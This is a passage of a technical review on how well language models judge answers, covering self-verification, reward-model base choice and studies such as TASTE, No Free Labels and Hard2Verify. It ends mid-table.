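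Solving ability may still help on hard problems. "Hard" here means hard for these fifteen models, so few if any of them could solve the problems reliably. On easy problems, accuracy climbed fastest among judges that solved more than 90% of them, and the same might happen on hard problems with a judge that could solve nearly all of them. Problems that were hard for the models of 2025 may be easy for a model of late 2026, and the flat line would then not apply to it. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way, because accuracy levelled off while the judges' pass rates were still rising.

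On hard natural-language reasoning problems, the judges did worse than chance, which may be partly due to the labels. These are multiple-choice questions, and the models answering them were right about 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing on a question with four options. Many of the answers labeled correct may therefore have bad reasoning behind them, and a judge that rejects one for its reasoning is marked wrong.

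All these comparisons are across models, so they don't show whether a single judge does better on the particular problems that it can solve.

### Whose answers the model judges

Zhou and colleagues pooled the answers from all their generators, whereas Lu and colleagues grouped answers by the model that generated them. They tested 21 instruction-tuned or reasoning models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. The nine datasets cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and three kinds of synthetic task, including Sudoku.

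The table shows how the results change as the judge's own solving ability rises.

| Answers from | Plain accuracy | False positive rate | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | rises | rises | smallest, and does not rise |
| The judge's family | rises | rises | rises slightly |
| Other families | rises | falls slightly | largest, and rises |

Plain accuracy is the least useful of these measures because a strong solver's own answers are mostly right, so it can score well by accepting nearly all of them. Answers from other model families are a fairer test because every judge faces a similar mix of right and wrong answers. On this test, better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers and produced larger gains, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' overall result.

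When models judged their own answers, the better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own. To test this, they converted the solutions of twelve of the smaller models into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Across the 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers and the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

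This is suggestive, but similarity could go with small gains even if judges had no bias. Two strong solvers will often write similar solutions because both are right. A strong generator also leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes are harder for any judge to catch. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally good solver from another family. If the model that wrote them accepted more of them, the difficulty of the mistakes probably wouldn't explain the difference.

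Within a family, larger models wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. They did not consistently reject more wrong ones, and the false positive rate often rose with size, for example when DeepSeek models judged each other. A bigger judge from the same family will therefore probably discard fewer correct answers, which saves compute, but it may accept just as many wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues also tested models before and after the training that teaches them to reason, which follows pretraining, bringing the total to 37 models. Comparing versions of the same pretrained model removes many of the differences between families. The training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. Both families became better judges of other families' answers, especially Qwen3, but gained less from judging their own. Some of the improvement may come from following instructions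 better, since models that have only been pretrained often struggle with the question-and-answer format.

### Why two studies of self-checking seem to disagree

By contrast, an older study by Song and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit a model gets from checking its own answers grows with its pretraining compute. They used only pretrained models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, and tested them mainly on grade-school and competition mathematics. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and scored each answer once.

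The relative gap is the improvement divided by the largest improvement still possible. With some ways of scoring, such as asking the model to reason and then give a mark from 1 to 10, it rose steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues suspect that it rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

Lu and colleagues' verifier gain is also an absolute measure, so part of the disagreement comes from how the gain is calculated. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and all the problems are equally hard. If the generator is right half the time, 70.4% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 20.4 points, or 41% of the possible improvement. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 95.5% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only 5.5 points but 55% of the possible improvement.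 So as a model gets better at solving problems, its self-checking can seem to get worse on Lu and colleagues' measure and better on Song and colleagues' relative measure, even if its judging is equally good throughout.

Lu and colleagues suspected instead that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check to find. In their own tests, the older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained something from self-checking, while the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing. To test their explanation, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". Qwen3 used them in 96% of its outputs and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

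The difference probably comes from later training, because the DeepSeek models were built from Qwen models. Still, a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and there are only four families to compare. The two families that check themselves most are also the strongest solvers, so they have the least room to improve. Reporting the relative gap for the same 21 models would help separate the two explanations. If that gap also stayed flat as solving ability rose, the lack of room could not be the full explanation.

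The two studies agree about judging other models' answers. Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes within the Llama 2 and Qwen-2 families, using one to write answers and the other to judge them. Even the absolute gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute when the generator was fixed, and it shrank as the generator got stronger when the judge was fixed. Lu and colleagues likewise found that better solvers were more useful judges of other model families' answers. The studies conflict only on self-checking, where changing the model changes both the judge and the answers.

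Song and colleagues also report that their weakest models, including Llama-2 7B and two Qwen models with half a billion parameters, gained nothing from checking their own answers with nearly all the scoring methods, even though they could solve some of the problems. One exception was filtering answers by the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct", which improved Qwen-2 0.5B's accuracy by 3.4 points. The same method added 5.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the cut-off score that worked best.

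The lower limit depends on the task. Only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models gained much from checking Sudoku solutions, even on four-by-four grids, although checking only means looking for repeated numbers. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the others barely changed. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics in pretraining but very few of people checking Sudoku. On trivia questions, none of the four gained as much as one percentage point, though the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against.

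### Judging research proposals

Every test so far has used questions with known answers. Much of what people would like AI to judge has no known answer, and a more capable model may not be a better judge of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

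To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each of which one researcher scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both proposals. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed about which was better an estimated 77% of the time.

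With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and probably by more, since the pairs reuse just 50 proposals. Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance, and the test can't rank the others, which scored as low as 41%. The results do show a gap between the models and the researchers, even though the same models did very well on many other tasks at the time.

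More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The other models tested this way did not improve consistently. Many were also sensitive to the order of the two proposals, and swapping them changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 points.

Models misjudged some pairs because they applied the wrong standard. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a research question, and the judges' instructions were not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Models did so anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, whereas guessing would have got about half. When the researchers removed the question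 from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so part of the gap can be closed without a more capable model.

The labels are also less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. They disagreed most often about how well a technique would work in practice, or how to weigh a proposal's importance against its novelty and its chance of success. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

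*TASTE* therefore doesn't contradict the results from mathematics and science. The closest equivalent to solving a problem is writing a good research proposal, and Baig and colleagues did not measure how well the models they tested as judges do that. A model can lead on coding and agent tasks and still write mediocre proposals. If so, its poor judgement of them would fit the link between solving and judging.

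## Why a model that cannot solve a problem tends to misjudge answers to it

Many judges check an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. A judge that gets the problem wrong will reject right answers and accept a wrong one if it has made the same mistake. This would explain why better solvers tend to be better judges. It also predicts which errors a weak solver will make when judging, and these predictions are much more accurate for problems with a short final answer than for proofs.

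### Judging by solving the problem again

Suppose a verifier solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It accepts a right answer whenever it solves the problem. It accepts a wrong answer only if it fails the problem and arrives at the same wrong answer. If c is the probability that two wrong answers coincide, then

TPR = p

FPR = (1 − p) · c

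balanced accuracy = ½ · [ 1 − c + p (1 + c) ]

These illustrative formulas assume that the verifier always judges this way and that its attempt is independent of the generator's. The table shows the results when wrong answers rarely coincide (c = 0.1) and when they often do (c = 0.5).

| Pass rate p | TPR | TNR, c = 0.1 | Balanced accuracy, c = 0.1 | TNR, c = 0.5 | Balanced accuracy, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
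| 0.3 | 30% | 93% | 61.5% | 65% | 47.5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 96% | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 95% | 92.5% |

When wrong answers rarely coincide, nearly all of a weak solver's errors as a verifier come from rejecting right answers. As the pass rate drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the TPR falls by 60 points and the TNR by only 6. The verifier with a pass rate of 0.3 rejects many right answers but is still useful. If half of a generator's answers are right, 81% of the answers it accepts are right. If wrong answers coincide half the time (c = 0.5), that share drops to 46%, which is worse than the 50% obtained without a verifier.

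A verifier improves a generator's answers only if its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate, which here means p > c / (1 + c). On a multiple-choice question with k options, if wrong answers are spread evenly, c is 1 / (k − 1) and the condition becomes p > 1 / k. The verifier then helps only if it solves the question more often than random guessing would.

This may explain why the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues did worse than chance on hard natural-language reasoning questions. One possible cause was right answers with bad reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues propose judging by comparison as another. A judge that works by comparison and always answers a three-option question wrong never accepts a right answer and rejects only half the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. The models solved the hard questions 10% to 30% of the time, below the guessing rate for three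 options but mostly above it for ten. As the formula predicts, balanced accuracy fell below 50% in the domain that included three-option questions, but not on the ten-option knowledge questions.

One of the three-option questions states that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, then asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key has "Uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B also answered "Uncertain". Qwen2.5-72B judged the reasoning in Llama's response mostly correct but rejected the response because Qwen's own answer was "No".

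### Why judges reject right answers to hard problems

If judges re-solve problems, they should reject more right answers as problems get harder. Zhou and colleagues tested this by splitting problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The TPR (the share of right answers accepted) rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in every subject and model family, while the TNR (the share of wrong answers rejected) showed no clear trend. The TPR pattern also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and for Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one of which told it to solve the problem first.

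The re-solving model correctly predicts a large change in TPR and a small one in TNR, but it overestimates TNR. With c = 0.1, it predicts a TNR of at least 90%, yet Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker solver.

To find out why judges reject correct answers, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct answers at each level of difficulty. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether GPT-4o had worked out any part of the solution itself in its written checks, and whether that part contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake, and the share was lower on easier problems.

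That figure is a rough guide to how often re-solving is to blame. It could be too high, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count even an implied claim about the right answer as a solution, and a check that ends by rejecting a right answer will often contain a false claim. It could also be too low, because GPT-4.1-mini may have missed mistakes in difficult mathematics even though it had the answer key.

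Some of the other 60.9% may not be judging errors, because the judge may have detected faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Such lucky answers probably make up a larger share of the right answers to hard problems, which alone would lower the TPR on those problems.

The re-solving model also overestimates how much solving ability matters. With c = 0.1, it predicts that raising the pass rate by 10 points raises balanced accuracy by 5.5 points. On a set of medium mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B had a pass rate of about 80% and a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 50% and 70% for a weaker model. The formula predicts that a 30-point difference in pass rate would raise balanced accuracy by 16.5 points, but the actual difference was about 5. On harder problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged answers equally well.

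Judges also misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, so either could have judged almost perfectly by comparing each answer with its own. Yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the more accurate judge was better at noticing subtle mistakes in other models' solutions, which is a different skill from solving the problem.

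Longer reasoning may help judges solve the problem themselves and compare results, because it gives them room to finish their own solution. When Zhou and colleagues let Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reason at length before each verdict, both the share of correct answers they accepted (TPR) and the share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) rose as problems became easier. However, two models from one family are weak evidence.

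### Giving the judge a right or a wrong answer

A stronger test compares one judge's verdicts on questions it can and cannot answer, then changes what the judge knows about the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did both. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions. Three experts marked each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

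Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the main test, they saw one right and one wrong response, in both orders, and had to pick the right one. They did this with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with an expert's answer as the reference. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The first number in each cell is for questions the judge had answered correctly, and the second is for questions it had got wrong.

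| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | An expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did better on the questions it could answer. This fits the re-solving model, but the questions a judge fails tend to be harder, and responses to them might be harder for anyone to judge. The last column makes that explanation less likely, because an expert's answer cuts the gap between the two groups from 0.48 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.01 for Llama, even though the questions and responses are the same. These judges mainly lacked the right answer. Yi is the exception, and its gap was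 small to begin with because it judged poorly on both groups.

The middle column shows the results when a judge has to rely on its own solution. Agreement rose for all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had answered incorrectly, it fell for four and stayed the same for Phi-4. This pattern is expected if the judge compares answers more strictly. But when the judges marked one response at a time, their own answers had no consistent effect, while expert answers still helped all five.

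Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong references, which people made by changing the final result in the expert answers while keeping the style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement over the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert's and 0.21 with the altered one. The altered references made judges reject correct responses, just as a judge's own mistakes would. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect. When the references were GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed were correct, agreement was 0.61, nearly as high as with the experts' own answers.

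The judges accepted many responses that contradicted the altered references. Usually they wrongly claimed that the response and the reference agreed, but sometimes a judge correctly judged that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

This is the best evidence that failing to find the answer causes bad verdicts, because the researchers changed the answer while keeping the judge and the responses the same. But the experts had the same reference solutions when they marked the responses, which favours judges that follow those solutions. GPT-4o also failed only about 60 of the 200 questions, so the estimates for those questions are less certain, especially where it marked single responses.

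### Shared mistakes

If a judge checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the generator. This should happen most often when a model judges its own answers, since a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again.

The evidence mostly suggests that judges favor their own wrong answers because they cannot solve the problem, rather than because they prefer their own style. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted a larger share of wrong responses when they had written those responses themselves. The difference was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and it shrank when they had an expert's. If judges only preferred their own style, an expert's answer would not obviously reduce the difference. But the difference did not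 disappear, and a judge that has the right answer has less reason to consider style, so the experiment cannot rule out such a preference.

Shared mistakes could also explain why Lu and colleagues found that better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer from other model families. Suppose a strong solver always solves the same 90% of problems and always fails the rest, while a weak one solves every problem half the time. When the strong solver judges its own wrong answers, it fails all of those problems again, so its FPR on them is c. The weak solver gets half of its failed problems right the second time, so its FPR is c / 2.

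If both models instead judge a third model whose wrong answers are spread evenly over all the problems, the strong solver's FPR falls to c / 10, because it can solve 90% of them, while the weak solver's stays at c / 2. The strong solver is therefore worse than the weak one at judging its own answers but better at judging another model's, even though it has no preference for its own style. Real models are less extreme, but the same thing will happen to some degree if stronger models fail more consistently. Researchers could test this by having each judge solve the problems separately, then counting how often its answers match the wrong answers it accepted.

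A model can miss an error that it would not have made itself. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot in general, not just for the model that made them.

### Judges that approve what they cannot follow

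In *Hard2Verify*, weak judges accepted nearly everything in olympiad proofs, as these results for single steps show. The re-solving model predicts the opposite, that a judge which cannot solve a problem will reject nearly everything.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
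| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

This is probably because most of these problems have no short answer to compare. The judge has to check each step for faults, and it seems to accept a step if it finds none. Its TNR is then the share of faults it can find, which is low if it does not understand the mathematics. Its TPR stays high because a judge that finds few real faults may also report few false ones.

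So a lack of solving ability can make a judge reject good answers when there is a final answer to compare, and accept bad ones when there is only an argument to read. Many real judges probably make both errors, which would help explain why the judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests depended less on solving ability than the formula predicts, and why they accepted more wrong answers.

### What a judge can find without solving the problem

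A reader can sometimes see that a solution contradicts itself without doing any calculation or knowing the right answer. In the muddled solution to the problem about the first six primes, Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that the sum of 2 and an odd prime is odd, but then added the probability of that case to its total for even sums and concluded that the sum is always even.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked their own solutions. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly (its verification rate) than it had written correctly (its solve rate). Pandit and colleagues conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator it checks.

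The comparison is too easy to support that conclusion. If a is the share of steps that are correct, then

verification rate − solve rate = (1 − a) · TNR − a · (1 − TPR)

A model judges steps more accurately than the generators write them if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Across the whole benchmark, 58% of the three generators' steps are correct, and Llama-3.3-70B judges 61% of the steps correctly, even though it misses nine in ten of the wrong ones.

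Marking steps wrong when they build on earlier mistakes also helps the verifier, since a model that catches one mistake early in a proof can get credit for every step that depends on it. And the share of correct steps makes a model look better at solving problems than the share of fully correct solutions does. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of its steps correctly, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

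Verdicts on whole solutions are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 marked at least one step as wrong in 59% of the benchmark's flawed solutions and approved 98% of the flawless ones. Although it almost never solved these problems, it could still tell many bad proofs from good ones, which it could not have done by relying on its own solutions. However, it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 26% of the flawed solutions, so it may have rejected some of the others for the wrong reason. It was also poor at finding errors in the two stronger models' work.

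These results show that a model can catch some mistakes in attempts at problems it cannot solve, but not that it catches most of them or that a weak model can check a much stronger one. Testing properly whether it catches most mistakes would require selecting problems that the judge fails on every attempt and seeing whether it can locate the errors in other models' solutions.

### Recognising facts

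A model can be a good judge of factual answers before it can give any right ones. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open models from four families on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. It regularly tested whether the models could supply the answer and whether they could tell it from a wrong one. The models always learned to recognize the right answer before they could supply it. For a time, they judged answers well above chance while almost never producing the right one, whereas the re-solving model predicts a balanced accuracy of at most 50%.

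After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real share prices and basketball scores for events with moderate coverage. The gap closed for the most widely covered events, where the models could both produce and recognise the answer.

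Recalling a fact requires picking one answer out of all possible ones, while recognising it only requires the answer to seem familiar next to the question. A model cannot judge a new proof this way, because the argument will not be in its training data. It might still recognise a theorem it would not have thought of using, and so check one step of a solution it could not have written.

The advantage depends on where the wrong answers come from. Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers to trivia questions, where the wrong answers were ones the model itself had found plausible. In the experiments with invented facts, the researchers supplied the wrong answers, which may have been easier to reject, just as "banana" is easier to rule out than "London" as the capital of France.

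Knowing the right answer did not guarantee a correct judgment either. In a further experiment, the researchers took facts the models had already learned, changed the answers, and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training sentences contained the new answer but no statement that the old one was now wrong.

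## Choosing the base model for a trained reward model

Zhou et al. and Lu et al. tested judges that had not been specifically trained to judge. Most reward models have been, and with that training, judging solutions well might no longer depend on being able to solve the problems. Thousands of labelled answers could teach a model to recognize a faulty solution even if it can't write a correct one. Or the labels might only bring out what the base model already knows, in which case a weak solver would make a weak reward model whatever data it was trained on.

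Experiments from 2024 to 2026 mostly show that a reward model's quality still depends on its base model after training. Reward models trained on the same data from different base models differ widely in quality, and in two series of reward models the larger ones gained more from training than the smaller ones. The main counterevidence comes from JudgeBench, where training brought an 8-billion-parameter judge's performance close to that of a 70-billion-parameter one.

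### Forty base models, one dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the base model affects a reward model. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, used a Llama 3 model as their base. To check whether Llama 3 was a good default, Ahrabian and colleagues took 40 chat models from ten developers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, and trained each as a reward model on the same data.

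The researchers trained one version of each model on pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and another on human ratings of the same responses for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The second version predicts each rating and combines the predictions into one score with a weighted sum. For each model and method, they tried ten learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data, so a poor result is less likely to come from a badly chosen learning rate.

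RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response, so random guessing scores 50%. The overall score averages four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Replacing the Llama model with the best model of similar size raised the overall score by 3 to 14 percentage points, and raised the reasoning score by more.

| Base model size | Learned from | Llama model's reasoning score | Best reasoning score in the size group | Reasoning gain (points) | Overall gain (points) |
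|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | pairs | 56.0 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 81.3 (Gemma-2-2B) | 25.3 | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 billion | pairs | 58.9 (Llama-3.2-3B) | 75.8 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 16.9 | 13.6 |
| Over 6 billion | pairs | 65.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 83.6 (Gemma-2-9B) | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Under 3 billion | marks | 70.2 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 84.8 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | marks | 59.3 (Llama-3.2-3B) | 85.3 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 26.0 | 3.1 |
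| Over 6 billion | marks | 84.7 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 94.3 (Gemma-2-9B) | 9.6 | 4.9 |

(The overall gains compare the Llama model with the best overall scorer in its group, which for the largest models trained on pairs was Qwen2.5-7B.)

Size explains some of this, since Gemma-2-2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, but it can't explain most of it. Among the models trained on marks, Qwen2.5-1.5B matched Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning with a fifth of the parameters. Scores also rose across three generations of Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, from 81.3% to 84.0% to 90.7%.

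After identical training on marks, the models' reasoning scores still ranged from 46.2% for Falcon3-1B to 94.3% for Gemma-2-9B. The training data may have made this spread wider than usual. It consists of general assistant responses, which teach little mathematics or programming, so the reward models had to rely on what their base models already knew. Ahrabian and colleagues also warn that a larger dataset might change the results for some models.

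The results from training on pairs are less trustworthy than those from training on marks. Falcon3-10B came third of the 40 when trained on marks but joint 33rd when trained on pairs from the same responses. The researchers saw much more overfitting and instability with pairs. Some of the large gains in the top half of the table may therefore reflect a Llama model that trained badly and might do better on another attempt.

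Training on marks gave a higher overall score than training on pairs for 37 of the 40 models, often by a wide margin, though the difference was smaller for some of the strongest. Scores ranged over 34 points for the models trained on marks and 22 points for those trained on pairs, so the choice of base model mattered at least as much with marks. These results don't clearly support the inference by Ahrabian and colleagues that training on marks depends less on the quality of the base model.

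### Predicting the best base model from benchmarks

Few developers have the budget to train 40 candidates. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore compared the reward models' scores with their base models' parameter counts, amounts of pretraining text, and results on more than 30 ordinary benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward model performance. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples designed to mislead language models.

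A correlation of 0.8 is less useful than it sounds. It leaves 36% of the variation unexplained, and in a group that runs from half a billion to ten billion parameters, much of the rest comes from tiny models being bad at everything. A developer already knows not to use those and needs to tell the good candidates apart. The researchers measured this with coverage:

coverage at k = (models in the top k on both the benchmark and RewardBench) / k

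Benchmarks were kept only if their coverage was at least 0.4 for the top five base models and 0.7 for the top ten. Even among these, the overlap was fairly low. The top five on a benchmark that only just passed would include two of the five best base models, and its top ten would include seven of the ten best. Five models picked at random would include about 0.6 of the best five, and ten would include about 2.5 of the best ten, so the benchmarks help a good deal, but a shortlist of five is too short.

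Combining benchmarks worked better. The researchers fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that can reduce the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Five predictors survived:

- HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which test whether a model can write working programs
- ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text
- IFEval, a test of following precise instructions
- the number of parameters

Over the top five to top ten, the combined prediction had 18% more overlap with the true ranking, on average, than the benchmark with the highest correlation.

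That improvement may shrink on new models. The researchers chose the regression's settings by cross-validation, but fitted it to all 40 models and apparently measured its coverage on the same 40. With over 30 candidate predictors and many closely related models (eleven are Qwen models), a regression can fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers also estimated how familiar each model was with code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites. Adding these estimates cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%, but this gain may shrink on new models for the same reasons.

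The five predictors also match what RewardBench tests. Coding makes up 69% of its reasoning tasks, safety is a separate category, and following instructions matters in chat. Someone building a reward model for mathematics has no reason to expect the same five to predict its quality. The regression gave no weight to the two mathematics benchmarks, but mathematical ability may still matter, because an elastic net often drops a predictor that overlaps with one it keeps.

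The two programming tests do measure solving ability, so their survival is consistent with the idea that trained reward models inherit that ability from their base models. But this is weak evidence, because nobody measured how often the 40 base models could solve RewardBench's own problems.

### Which training stage to start from

Developers usually release a chat model after several stages of training, and any of the intermediate versions could serve as the base. Ahrabian and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The most informative are the Tülu 3 models from the research institute Ai2, which published a version after each stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The scores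 below are for reward models trained on marks.

| Starting model | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimisation | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3, another chat version | 74.0 | 81.1 |

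Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall score by 11.3 points, or 15.5% of the pretrained model's score. Most of this gain came from safety and harder chat, while reasoning rose by 6.7 points. The two later stages then lowered the overall score by 4 points and the reasoning score by 7.3, which left the finished Tülu model a slightly worse base for reasoning than the pretrained model.

The reinforcement learning stage was meant to improve the model's mathematics, but it lowered the reasoning score, which doesn't fit easily with the view that a better solver makes a better reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising. They point out that only 31% of the reasoning tasks are mathematical, so a loss on code could hide a gain in mathematics, but they leave the question open.

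One series of models is also weak evidence for a general rule. When the Tülu models were trained on pairs instead of marks, the reinforcement learning stage raised the reasoning score by 2.2 points, although the version after supervised fine-tuning was still the best. Meta's chat version, also a finished product, came within 1.1 points of the supervised fine-tuned version on reasoning. An earlier-stage model is worth trying if a developer can get one, but it won't necessarily be better.

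*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models that write out their reasoning judged mathematics answers more accurately when built from reasoning-trained models than from chat models. The paper tested generative reward models that compare two responses. Half started from Qwen2.5 chat models, and half from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples, largely long reasoning written by its R1 model. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy on pairs of mathematics answers was 83.9% with the reasoning-trained base and 67.0% with the chat base. At 32 billion, it was 91.8% and 80.2%.

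The type of reward model may explain why extra training in reasoning helped in one case and not in the other. A generative reward model can use long reasoning when it writes its verdict, but a scalar reward model outputs a score without writing anything, so the ability to work through a problem in text may be of little use to it. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by training both types from the same series of base models.

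### Does a larger base model help?

The RM-R1 models built from chat models were trained in two steps. They first learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgments from stronger models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3 correcting the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for choosing the better response. The models built from reasoning-trained models skipped the first step. The chat-based models are instructed to solve a reasoning problem themselves before comparing the responses, so their judgments depend on how well they can solve it.

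*CodeScaler* offers a second comparison of model sizes. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models for programming, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 52,600 pairs of programs. One program in each pair had passed all the tests for its problem and the other had failed at least one. Each model started from a general reward model that the company Skywork had already built on a Qwen3 model, rather than from a plain language model.

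Both groups used RM-Bench, a test whose right and wrong responses differ in small ways and vary in style. Random guessing scores about 50%. Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on choosing the best of eight programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward models | Test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
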